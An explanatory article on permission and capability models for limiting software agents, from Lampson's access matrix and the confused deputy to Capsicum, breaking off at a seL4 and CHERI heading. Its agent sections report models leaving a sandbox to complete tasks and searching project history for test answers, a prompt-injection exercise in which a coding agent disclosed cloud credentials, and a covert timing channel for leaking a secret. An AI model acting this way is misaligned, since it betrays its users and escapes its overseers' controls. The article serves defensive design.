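# Permission and capability models for limiting what software agents can do

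## Software agents and the permissions they inherit

A software agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Coding agents are the familiar kind. A developer describes a bug in plain English, and the agent reads and edits files, runs the tests and reports back. The agent needs permissions to do this. A permission is an operation that the system lets a program perform directly, such as reading a particular file. A coding agent on a laptop usually gets its permissions in the simplest way, by running under the developer's account, which lets it do anything the account may do.

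Operating systems adopted rules for what each program may do in the 1960s, when many people began to share one computer. By 1975, researchers had worked out much of the vocabulary still in use. Permission models describe such rules in general. Capability models are a type of permission model in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. Engineers now apply these models to software agents, hoping to give an agent enough rights to do its job and few others.

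### What happens when an agent fixes a bug

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from, out of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the current folder, and the developer's request. The model then returns either a message for the developer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, change a file or use a service. For a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

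A tool call is only text, and it has no effect until the harness acts on it. The shell tool in Codex takes a command, a working folder and a time limit. Bolin's sample call contains the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness reads the call and starts a process (a running program) to carry out the command. The process inherits its user identity from the harness, which got it from the developer's login. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that identity against the file's access rules. The request doesn't record that a model chose the command, or why, so the kernel handles it exactly as it would if the developer had typed the same command by hand.

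Codex can run its own shell tool in a sandbox, which enforces limits on what a running program can access. Bolin adds that this sandbox does not cover tools from elsewhere, such as those that users connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Those tools must enforce their own limits, so an agent's limits can be tight with one tool and very loose with another.

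*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small task. An agent must carry a time-out option, which sets how long a program waits before giving up, from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. The agent starts with the API file, one test file and `pytest`, which runs the tests. It later needs the serialization file, but it never needs `notes/packaging.md`, a plausible-looking document in the same project.

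When the job runs on an ordinary laptop, the agent's process can use three credentials that the time-out fix doesn't need. One is a cloud key in `~/.aws/credentials`, which opens the company's servers to anyone who presents it. The others are saved logins to the team's shared code repository and to a package registry, a service from which other people's programs download code libraries.

### Subjects, objects and rights

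Lampson (1971) introduced the access matrix, the field's standard way of recording who may do what, in *Protection*. Each row stands for a subject, an active entity such as a process or user account, and each column stands for an object to be protected. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "write". (Lampson called the row a "domain" and the right an "access attribute"; "subject" became common later.) The system lets subject *s* perform operation *r* on object *o* exactly when *r* is in *A*[*s*, *o*], the set of rights in their cell.

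For the laptop, a small part of the matrix might look like this:

| Subject | `src/api.py` | `src/serialization.py` | Cloud key file | Shared repository | Package registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's text editor | read, write | read, write | read, write | fetch, push | download, publish |
| Coding agent | read, write | read, write | read, write | fetch, push | download, publish |
| Backup program, under its own account | read | read | read | none | none |
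| Hypothetical agent limited to the task | read, write | read, write | none | none | none |

The editor and the agent have identical rows because both run under the developer's account. The two columns on the right describe objects on remote servers, which check access using the saved login that a process presents. The matrix records only the outcome of a check, not where it happens.

Real systems don't store the whole table, since almost every cell is empty. Lampson describes two ways to divide it. One is by column, with each object carrying a list of the subjects that may use it and how. This is an access control list. The list for `src/serialization.py` would have two entries, the developer's account with read and write and the backup account with read. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as a list of "principals", the entities that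 the system grants authorizations to and holds accountable. In CTSS, an early time-sharing system that Lampson cites, the principal was the logged-in user. Files on laptops today still mostly work this way, which is awkward for agents. The lists name accounts, so the developer can't add an entry giving the agent read-only access until someone makes the agent a separate subject, by giving it its own account or a sandbox.

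Each row of the matrix forms a capability list, which contains everything one subject may use and its rights to each item. The hypothetical limited agent's list would have two entries. Lampson points out that rows are convenient for finding everything a given domain can access, which a developer would surely want to know before starting an agent. Access control lists immediately show who can access the cloud key, but a developer would have to check every object on the machine to find out what the agent can access.

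The two kinds of list can hold the same facts, but the matrix records only the rights held at one moment, and systems with the same matrix can differ in how rights move from one program to another. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the formal equivalence of the two kinds of system a myth that hides the advantages of capabilities. Lampson did include rules for moving rights. He attached a "copy flag" to each right so that a subject could hold the right without being able to pass it on. His reason was that an "undebugged subordinate domain", a description that fits a coding agent fairly well, might otherwise give access away.

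### Ambient authority and least privilege

To read the time-out code, the agent's process passes the kernel a file name, `src/api.py`. To read the cloud key, it passes another, `~/.aws/credentials`. Any program can produce either string, and neither carries a right to the file. The kernel decides whether to allow access based on the account the process runs under. Security researchers call this ambient authority: a program gets rights from whoever runs it, and those rights apply to anything it names, without anyone granting them for the purpose. The developer in the example never chose to give the agent the cloud key, and the process has no way to indicate to the kernel that it needs a file only for the time-out task.

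Inheriting permissions conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The inherited row in the table holds ten rights over five objects, but the task needs only four of those rights. On a real laptop, with many thousands of files, the task would need a far smaller share. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle is that fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error. They add that investigators then have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

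A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, says that a system should deny all access except what it lists as permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to list a permission, something stops working and a user complains. If the system instead allowed everything except what it listed as forbidden, a forgotten entry would allow access that should be denied, and people might never notice in normal use.

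Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, follows the principle for some operations but not others. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as it stood in June 2026, the developer has to switch the sandbox on. Shell commands inside it can write only to the working folder and can't contact any network domain until someone allows it. However, they can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders. The default denials do not include `~/.aws/credentials` or the folder that holds login keys for remote machines, so the developer has to add those. The default is presumably meant to accommodate build tools, which read settings and libraries from all over a disk, but it's easy to overlook a missing entry in a list of denied folders.

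### What does the checking

An access matrix only describes permissions, so something has to enforce them. The ideal enforcer is a reference monitor, a component that checks every access, cannot be altered by the programs it governs, and is small enough for people to verify that it works. Saltzer and Schroeder treat the first condition as a separate principle, complete mediation, and point out that a system that saves the results of checks to run faster must update them whenever rights change.

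Every tool call passes through the harness, but the harness is not a complete reference monitor because a process it starts can open files without making another tool call. Suppose the developer lets the agent run `pytest` without asking. The harness finds `pytest` on its list of allowed commands and starts the process. `pytest` then executes whatever code the test files contain, which could include a line that opens the cloud key. That access bypasses the harness but still goes through the kernel, which handles every request to open a file. Anthropic's documentation also distinguishes between the harness, which checks the text of a command before it runs, and the operating system, which restricts the running process even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

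The kernel therefore comes much closer to meeting the first condition. It does poorly on the third, since a modern kernel has millions of lines of code, all of them part of the trusted computing base, the code that must be correct for the boundary to hold. Even a perfect monitor would not protect the key on the laptop, because it would enforce the matrix it was given, and that matrix allows the coding agent to read the key.

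### Why agents strain rules made for ordinary programs

The text editor's row also contains the cloud key, but few developers worry about it. They rely on the editor's code, which has no step that opens the key and sends it somewhere, and which won't change its behavior from one day to the next. Excess permissions have been tolerable for decades largely because most programs leave them unused. Relying on this was always risky, and Lampson observed as early as 1971 that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply just as strongly to programs.

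The gamble is much worse with an agent, because the model picks each command during the run, and the same request may produce different commands on another day. A developer cannot tell from the agent's source code whether it will open `~/.aws/credentials`, because the harness contains only a general instruction to run whatever commands the model outputs.

The other difference is that the harness adds the output of every tool call to the prompt, so whatever the agent reads helps determine what it does next. `cat` prints a comment in `src/api.py` and exits, but the same comment can change an agent's next command. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they plant text in the agent's instructions or in material it reads to steer its actions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, traces the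 weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. It distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's own input, from indirect injection, which arrives in a web page, document or tool result. Its example is an email from a stranger with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. For a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro lists repository files, issue reports, retrieved documentation and tool descriptions as possible carriers.

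Training reduces the danger of prompt injection but does not remove it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports results for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the success rate was 5 to 6% after 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt. These results are good, but they are the developer's own, and an attacker who can plant text in public repositories has no reason to stop at one attempt.

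### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of software agents by whether they begin with outside attackers, the user, or the model.

A user can do harm through malice or carelessness. A developer might tell the agent to bypass an irritating check, or to run a cleanup command that deletes more than expected. Restricting the agent's permissions is an awkward remedy, because the developer legitimately holds those rights and can often give them back to the agent.

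The model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Sometimes it simply makes a mistake, such as misreading the task and publishing a half-finished package to the registry. Other cases look more like misconduct. Anthropic reports that its models have left a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It also doubts that better models will reduce the risk, because although they make fewer obvious mistakes, they are better at finding unanticipated ways around restrictions.

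An attacker works from outside, by prompt injection or by conventional attacks on the harness and the software around it. Real cases can involve the attacker, the user and the model. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction to disclose cloud credentials. The agent disclosed them in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher played an outside attacker, the user was innocent, and the model did what its user appeared to want, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have prevented the disclosure, because whoever is at fault, an agent cannot disclose credentials that are kept out of its sandbox.

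That is a strong argument for narrow permissions, but it applies only to the rights that someone has removed. The hypothetical agent in the bottom row of the table has no cloud key, yet it can still write a wrong time-out into `src/serialization.py`, or something worse if an attacker prompts it to. A developer who later runs that code will run it with all the rights of their own account.

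## What a program may do and what it can bring about

If the limited agent from the time-out task adds a line to `src/serialization.py` that opens the cloud key, the key will be opened when the developer runs the file. The kernel checks and allows each step, although the agent's row in the access matrix still has "none" under the cloud key.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers only what a program may do directly, while authority covers everything it can bring about, either directly or through other programs that act on its requests. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), illustrates the difference with two programs called Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the accounts on a Unix machine. Bob does not, but he can send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever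 text Bob sends, Bob has authority to write to the file. That authority depends on two permissions (Alice's to write to the file and Bob's to talk to Alice) and on how Alice's code behaves. An access matrix can record the permissions but not the behavior.

The difference between permission and authority also matters for keeping secrets. In *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of the two terms, the security researcher Alan Karp gives the example of a website's home page. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains the page, but the server sends the contents to anyone who asks. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly think the file was a good place to keep secrets. Karp adds that a program's authority changes whenever a program it calls starts to behave differently, even if nobody has changed a permission.

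Miller, who took part in the same discussion, points out that permission never exceeds authority. A list of an agent's permissions is therefore a minimum for what the agent can cause, although people usually read such a list as a maximum. It also leaves the principle of least privilege ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. (The vocabulary isn't settled even among these writers: Miller and colleagues, in the paper on capability myths, use "authority" for any ability to access a resource.)

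What counts as a permission also depends on the system. A harness might offer the model a tool called "publish" that uploads a package to a registry. Using that tool is a permission in the harness, which can allow or refuse it. The kernel has no "publish" operation and handles only a process that opens a network connection and sends bytes. In Miller's summary, permission is relative to a frame of reference and authority is not, because the package ends up in the registry either way.

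### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A program can also accidentally let others use its authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form the machine can run.

1. Tymshare's staff kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. They had built it to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, and it wrote these to a file called STAT in the same directory.
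2. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler could write to the customer's files because it also ran with the customer's rights.
4. SYSX contained another file, BILL, which held the billing information. One customer gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging output.
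5. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The system found that the compiler's license covered BILL, and opened it. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted for others, using rights from both its customer and its license. Only the license gave it access to BILL, but the system accepted the request because rights from either source were enough.

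The system had correctly identified the compiler and its license, so better identification would not have helped. Narrowing the license to STAT, the one file the compiler needed, would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the place for debugging output. Hardy warns that any other solution must protect STAT too. In the access matrix, the cell for the compiler and STAT must contain "write" when the compiler is storing statistics but not when it is storing a customer's output. The subject, object and operation are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on those three can separate them. The cases differ in whom the compiler is acting for, and the request to open a file doesn't record that.

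The compiler's programmers couldn't easily have added a check of their own either. The compiler couldn't refuse all output to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send it there. A check for the name SYSX wasn't practical, because nobody had thought of that name when the code was written, and some people had legitimate access to files there. A check for the name BILL would have missed every other sensitive file. Hardy argues that the code was correct until the staff added the license, and that they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to foresee the problem.

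Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two sets of rights to use for a request. If the compiler asked to open BILL under the customer's rights, the request failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights, and the fix didn't cover rights over things other than files. By then, the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy concluded that a customer should hand over a file's name together with the right to write to it, as capability systems require.

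### How far an agent is a confused deputy

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls agents built on language models "confused deputies by construction" because they act on instructions in ordinary language that may come from an attacker. In its example, a user asks an email agent to summarize one message. If the agent can also send, forward and delete mail, the message's author may be able to make it send mail from the user's mailbox, despite having no access to that mailbox. Much as in the Tymshare case, someone without permission chooses what to act on, and the program uses its own permission to do it.

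Iyer and Babu describe the deputy's mistake as misusing a capability that it should not have held. That description fits the email agent, which doesn't need to send anything to write a summary, but it fits the compiler less well. According to Miller and colleagues, the compiler's fault was to use its access for the wrong purpose, and the STAT file shows that this fault can remain even when a program holds only the rights it needs. Similarly, an agent whose user asks it to read the inbox and reply to people needs both rights, and planted text can still change what it writes and to whom.

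The comparison with Hardy's compiler fails at a more basic point. The compiler never mixed up its two jobs. One part of its code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so a programmer could say in advance which rights each part should use. The compiler only lacked a way to specify those rights in its requests. An agent has that problem and a worse one, which is that the model may confuse the user's request with a stranger's text because both reach it in the same prompt. Even if the agent has a separate right for each purpose, it may use the user's right to carry out the stranger's request. Miller and colleagues similarly say that removing ambient authority makes it possible for deputies in general to avoid confusion, but that a deputy must still keep track of what each right is for.

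The rights also differ. The compiler had two sets and could have used the second, but a coding agent on a laptop has only the developer's, and someone who plants a comment in a source file doesn't add any. A harness could try to create the missing second set by marking each piece of text with its origin and limiting what outside text can trigger. Iyer and Babu's defence depends on something like this. It hides a risky tool until trusted steps have established certain facts, such as that the user has confirmed the recipient. In their tests, the defence broke down once planted text could forge such a fact.

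Even perfect labels of origin would not have helped in the exercise at Anthropic in which an employee gave Claude Code an attacker's prompt, because the request did come from the user. Hardy's story explains well how an agent can do damage on behalf of someone with no rights, but his remedy assumes that the deputy knows whom it is working for.

### Can a right ever reach a given program?

So far the permissions have been fixed, but in practice they change as programs create files, share them and pass on access. A developer might want to know whether the agent could ever gain the right to publish packages, however long it runs and whatever the programs around it do.

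Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalized this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model has an access matrix and a finite set of commands that can change it. Each command checks for certain rights in certain cells and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For instance, a sharing command might check whether one subject owns a file and, if so, enter "read" for another subject in that file's column. The commands may run in any order.

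A system is safe for a right *r* if no sequence of commands, starting from the given matrix, ever enters *r* into a cell that didn't have it before. The developer asks a narrower question, whether some sequence leads to a matrix in which *r* is in *A*[*s*, *o*] for one particular subject *s* and object *o*. Both versions concern the intermediate matrices as well as the last one. Harrison and colleagues show why this matters with a command for "indirect" reading, which enters a read right and immediately deletes it. The matrix is the same before and after, but the subject was briefly able to read the file.

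It is sometimes easy to tell whether anyone can ever gain a right. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, describes a small system in which Alice owns a file and nobody has the right to read it. The only command that grants "read" requires the giver to have that right already, so nobody can ever get it, and the system is safe for "read".

Harrison and colleagues proved that no general method exists. The safety question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every set of commands and every starting matrix. As Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, outlines, the proof makes a protection system imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. The imitation works roughly like this:

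- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the subject for the next square, which keeps the squares in order.
- The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, stored with the square that the machine is reading.
- Each instruction of the machine becomes a command. It tests for the current state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol, and enters the new state at the neighbouring square.
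- When the machine runs off the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject and links it to the last one.

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for safety could therefore tell whether any given Turing machine will ever finish, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. With some sets of commands, predicting which rights will appear in an access matrix is as hard as predicting what any program will do.

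Tripunitara and Li showed that the developer's narrower question is undecidable too. This follows from adding one command that checks whether the final-state right has appeared anywhere and, if so, can enter "publish" into any cell. The agent can then obtain "publish" exactly when the machine finishes.

Harrison and colleagues stress that this result doesn't stop anyone from proving a particular system safe. They compare it to the fact that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people routinely design programming languages with provably unambiguous grammars. According to Miller, the paper shows that designing undecidable rules is possible and "depressingly easy", but readers often take it to mean that safety is never decidable.

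Only some restrictions on the commands help. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question remains undecidable in monotonic systems, where nobody can take rights away. It becomes decidable if each command may perform only one operation, because a command then cannot both create a subject and give it rights, so the imitation tape cannot grow. The original proof for this case contained an error, which Tripunitara and Li corrected. Harrison and colleagues call such systems not very realistic. A harness that lets agents start other agents and pass rights to them needs to create a subject and give it rights in a single command.

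### Take and grant

Another approach, used in the take-grant model, is to fix a small set of rules in advance and study what they allow. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a security textbook, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with presenting the model in 1976, the same year as the undecidability result. Lipton and Snyder published a fuller treatment in 1977. The model's safety question is decidable in linear time, so a system twice as large takes about twice as long to check.

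The model draws the matrix as a graph. Each subject or object is a point, and an arrow from *x* to *y* carries the rights that *x* has over *y*. Besides ordinary rights such as "read", an arrow can carry two special ones, "take" and "grant". Only subjects can act, and they have four rules:

- **Take:** if *x* has "take" over *y*, and *y* has some right over *z*, then *x* can acquire that right over *z*.
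- **Grant:** if *x* has "grant" over *y*, and *x* has some right over *z*, then *x* can give *y* that right over *z*.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up rights that it has.

Suppose a coding agent can submit jobs to a build service, which turns source code into packages and publishes them. The agent has "grant" over the build service, since a job can give the service access to things. The build service has "publish" over the package registry. The agent has no arrow to the registry at all, and it doesn't have "take" over the build service, so it cannot simply help itself. Four steps are nevertheless enough:

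| Step | Rule | Who acts | Right that appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create | Agent | Agent has "take" and "grant" over a new folder |
| 2 | Grant | Agent | Build service has "grant" over the folder |
| 3 | Grant | Build service | Folder has "publish" over the registry |
| 4 | Take | Agent | Agent has "publish" over the registry |

For example, an agent creates a folder for build results and gives a service access to it. The service saves its registry login in the folder, and the agent reads the login there.

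Step 3 needs the build service to cooperate, and the model assumes that every subject will do so if that helps the right to spread. This assumption is reasonable here because a build service that runs whatever commands a job contains will cooperate with anyone who can write a job. It also makes the question easier to answer. When all the points involved are subjects, the direction of the "take" and "grant" arrows does not matter, because cooperating subjects can always pass a right backwards through a newly created point, as the agent and the service do here. To find out whether the agent can get "publish", an algorithm only has to follow "take" and "grant" arrows from the agent, ignoring their direction, and check whether it reaches a subject that already has the right. Files and other passive objects complicate the test because they cannot act, but it still takes linear time.

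If the team removes the "grant" arrow, no "take" or "grant" connects the agent and the build service, though the agent can write to a source file that the service can read. The algorithm correctly reports that the right to publish can never reach the agent. But if the service builds and publishes whatever is in the file, the agent has the authority to publish without ever getting the permission, just as Bob could write to `/etc/passwd` through Alice.

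To cover such cases, an analysis has to bound authority. Miller distinguishes three sets of things that a program might bring about. Eventual authority, *EA*, is what it will actually be able to do, which nobody can compute in general because it depends on how every program involved behaves. The topology-only bound, *TA*, uses just the arrangement of permissions and assumes that influence flows wherever they let it. The behavior-based bound, *BA*, also takes account of what some of the programs are known to do. The sets are nested:

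*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*

An effect missing from either of the larger sets is also missing from *EA*, so these bounds can rule an effect out but cannot confirm that it is in *EA*. Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for a small programming language.

Suppose the build service only checks the formatting of the agent's file, and publishes from a separate release branch that the agent cannot change. *TA* still includes a path from the agent to the registry, because the service can read the agent's file and publish to the registry. *BA* can leave that path out if someone has examined the service's code and found that it does not pass the file's contents to the registry. Reading the agent's own code gives no such assurance, so a careful analyst would assume the worst of the agent and look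 for tighter bounds in the behavior of the ordinary programs around it, whose code can at least be read.

### Leaks that no permission controls

In 1973, Lampson described the confinement problem, which even a perfect bound of this kind does not solve. A customer gives confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program won't pass it on to anyone else. Lampson pointed out that information can get out even if the program can't write to shared files or send messages.

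Some of the channels through which a program can leak data are legitimate outputs. A service that charges for its work must send a bill, and the amount can encode a few facts about the data. A coding agent, whose purpose is to return code and explanations, could hide far more, for example in its choice of variable names.

Programs can also communicate through covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file might run in a sandbox with no network access or shared folders, while an attacker's program runs on the same machine under a different account. The agent's process keeps the processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and leaves it idle for one second to signal a 0, and the attacker's program reads each bit by timing its own work. At that speed, sending a 256-bit secret takes a little over four minutes. Every entry in the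 access matrix is correct, and neither program has made a request that a reference monitor could refuse. Designers can slow such channels, for example by giving every program fixed slices of time, but this wastes computing power, and any other shared component may offer another channel.

Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels from their analysis because they are examining models, which cover only overt causes. Their bounds on authority, and Miller's, therefore apply only to effects that travel by permitted routes. This limitation is fairly narrow, because a covert channel carries only information and needs a receiver that is monitoring for the signal. For example, an agent cannot use processor timing to delete a database unless the receiving program has the right to delete it and acts on the signal.

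The distinction no longer holds when a right is just information. Miller and colleagues note that some capability systems represent a capability as a string of bits, which can go anywhere data can, while most keep capabilities in a protected form that programs can use but not copy out as data. The cloud key on the developer's laptop is also just a string, so a covert channel that leaks it also gives the recipient the right to use it.

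## Capabilities in operating systems

Hardy proposed fixing the compiler problem by passing a file's name together with the right to write to it. The idea was more than twenty years old when he described the problem in 1988. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) describes a design for a supervisor, the controlling part of an operating system, for computers that run many people's programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the version published in 1966 introduced the word "capability", although a few earlier machines, including some from Burroughs, already had similar ways of addressing memory.

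### A name and a right in one

In this design, every computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry contains a pointer to one object and the actions that the computation may perform on it. For a block of memory, these are combinations of reading, writing and executing. The entry also records whether the computation owns the object, since an owner may delete it or give others access. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, puts the classical definition as a pair:

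*c* = (*o*, *R*)

Here *o* identifies the object and *R* is the set of permitted operations. A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list. If the program requests operation *r* with entry *i*, the supervisor looks up entry *i*, finds (*o*, *R*), and allows the request exactly when *r* is in *R*. For the time-out task, the agent's list might be:

| Entry | Object | Operations |
|---|---|---|
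| 0 | `src/api.py` | read, write |
| 1 | The test file | read |
| 2 | `src/serialization.py` | read, write |

The agent can still produce the text `~/.aws/credentials`, but in a pure capability system no operation accepts it. The agent can only make requests using entry 0, 1 or 2 in its list. It can't add an entry, because the supervisor keeps the list out of the agent's reach and changes it only under fixed rules, so the agent can't forge a capability.

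Several familiar things resemble capabilities but lack one of these features:

| | Picks out one resource | Carries a right | Works when copied as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | yes | no | yes |
| Password | no, usually an account | yes | yes |
| Linux "capability" flag | no | yes | no |
| Entry in a C-list | yes | yes | no |

The Linux flags cause the most confusion because they are also called capabilities, and course notes from the University of Washington warn students not to mistake them for capabilities in this sense. The flags divide up the power of root, the all-powerful administrator account. One flag, `CAP_CHOWN`, lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. Miller and colleagues point out that the set of flags is fixed, while files are constantly created and deleted, so the flags can't express access to `src/serialization.py` alone.

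Passwords are a less clear case, because some capability systems, such as Amoeba, combine an object's name and the right to use it in one long, unguessable string of bits.

### How a program comes to hold a reference

In the stricter systems, where a capability is a protected reference to an object, a program can get one in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** the program already has the reference when the system starts.
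- **Parenthood:** the program creates an object and so receives a reference to it.
- **Endowment:** whoever creates the program gives it some of their own references at that moment.
- **Introduction:** a program that has references to both the receiver and the object sends one to the other.

A harness might create a scratch folder (parenthood), start the agent's process with a reference to `src/api.py` (endowment), and later send it a reference to `src/serialization.py` (introduction). On an ordinary laptop, the agent can also gain access to a file by knowing or guessing its name.

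Introduction can connect two objects only if a path between them already exists, as Miller and colleagues point out. If nothing that can reach the agent also has a reference to the cloud key, no sequence of messages will give the agent one.

The same rules prevent the compiler's error. Suppose the agent submits a job to the build service and chooses a file for the log, while the service keeps usage records in its own file. If the agent sends a path, it can send the path of the usage records, and the service will overwrite them using its own rights. If it must send a capability to write the log, it can't choose the usage records, because it has no capability for them. The service writes its records with one capability and the agent's log with another, so even the usage records, the equivalent of Tymshare's STAT file, are safe.

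The service's programmers can still undo this protection. Miller and colleagues compare rights to keys, and warn that a deputy that tries every key until one works can be confused again. Capabilities also do not identify whose instructions a language model is following.

### Weaker rights and rights that end

A program that has a capability can pass on a weaker version of it, which is called attenuation. The simplest method is to remove operations from *R*, so that the receiver gets (*o*, *R′*) with *R′* ⊆ *R*. For example, the harness can write to the test file but give the agent only read access.

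Another method is to put an intermediary object in front of the real one. The agent gets a reference to the intermediary, which forwards some requests and rejects others. The intermediary can apply any rule a programmer can write, such as "append only" or "no more than ten changes". The drawback is that its code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

An intermediary also makes revocation possible. Miller and colleagues describe a pair of small objects, F and R, which would work like this for the agent:

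1. The harness, which has a reference to `src/serialization.py`, creates F and R. F passes requests to R, and R passes them to the file.
2. The harness gives F to the agent and keeps R. The agent uses F as if it were the file.
3. When the tests pass, the harness tells R to stop, and R drops its reference to the file.

The agent still has F, but F no longer gives access to anything. If the agent gave F to a helper program, the helper loses access at the same moment, even if the harness has no record of the helper. The method dates from Redell's 1974 *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, which studied the conflict between letting programs pass rights on freely and taking those rights back later.

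### Capsicum

The early capability systems were mostly research projects and were not widely used. In 2010, Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented *Capsicum*, which added capabilities to FreeBSD, a widely used Unix-like operating system. According to FreeBSD's manual, Capsicum first appeared in version 9.0.

Unix already had something close to a C-list. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the path once and returns a small number, the file descriptor, which the process then uses to access the file. A descriptor has meaning only within the process that holds it, and a process can't forge one. But an ordinary Unix process can get more descriptors by naming more files. Descriptors also allow too much, since even a read-only one lets the process try to change the file's access rules.

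Capsicum limits how a process can get new descriptors with a system call, `cap_enter`, that puts the process into capability mode. Every process it starts is also in this mode, and none of them can leave it. The kernel denies them access to global namespaces, the sets of names that all programs share, such as file paths, process IDs, and network addresses. A process can normally query or change about 3,000 system settings by name, but Watson and colleagues left roughly 30 available in capability mode. The process keeps the descriptors it already has, and other processes can send it more.

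A descriptor for a folder gives access to what is inside it. If descriptor 4 refers to the project's `src` folder, the agent's process can use it to open `api.py`, but the kernel rejects `../notes/packaging.md` and any path that starts from the root directory. Capsicum banned `..` even where the path would have stayed inside the folder, because its designers thought more complex checks were riskier.

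Capsicum limits what a process can do with a descriptor by attaching a set of permitted operations to it, chosen from about 60. A process can derive a capability with fewer rights from one it holds, but never one with more. In the original version, a capability was a wrapper around a descriptor. According to FreeBSD's *cap_enter.2*, a later overhaul gave every descriptor its own set of rights, which a process can reduce directly. The 2010 kernel checked the rights in the single function that turns a descriptor number into an open file. The designers changed what that function requires from its callers, so the compiler could flag any code they had forgotten to update. This helped bring a large kernel closer to complete mediation.

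Watson and colleagues then adapted several existing programs. The easiest was `tcpdump`, which prints network traffic and had a history of security bugs in the code that interprets it. The program opens what it needs at the start and then only reads and prints, so two added lines were enough to put it in capability mode before it handled any traffic. But it could still read the user's key presses from the terminal until the team removed that right. It also could no longer look up the names of internet hosts, because a library it used didn't open a settings file until the first lookup. The team had to switch to a different lookup service.

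`gzip`, which compresses files, needed more work. The team split it into one part that opens the files and a sandboxed part that compresses them, with access only to an input and an output descriptor. The change took 409 lines, about 16% of the program's size. The new version at first seemed faster than the old one because a bug kept the user's choice of compression level from reaching the sandbox. After the team fixed the bug, each run took about 2.4 milliseconds longer than with the old version, regardless of file size.

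The sandbox for Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, took about 100 lines of code with Capsicum and 22,350 on Windows, where it relied on access control lists. The comparison somewhat overstates Capsicum's advantage, because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into separate processes that exchange messages. Despite its much longer code, the Windows sandbox didn't control network connections, or files on USB sticks that used a format without access control lists.

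### seL4 and CHERI

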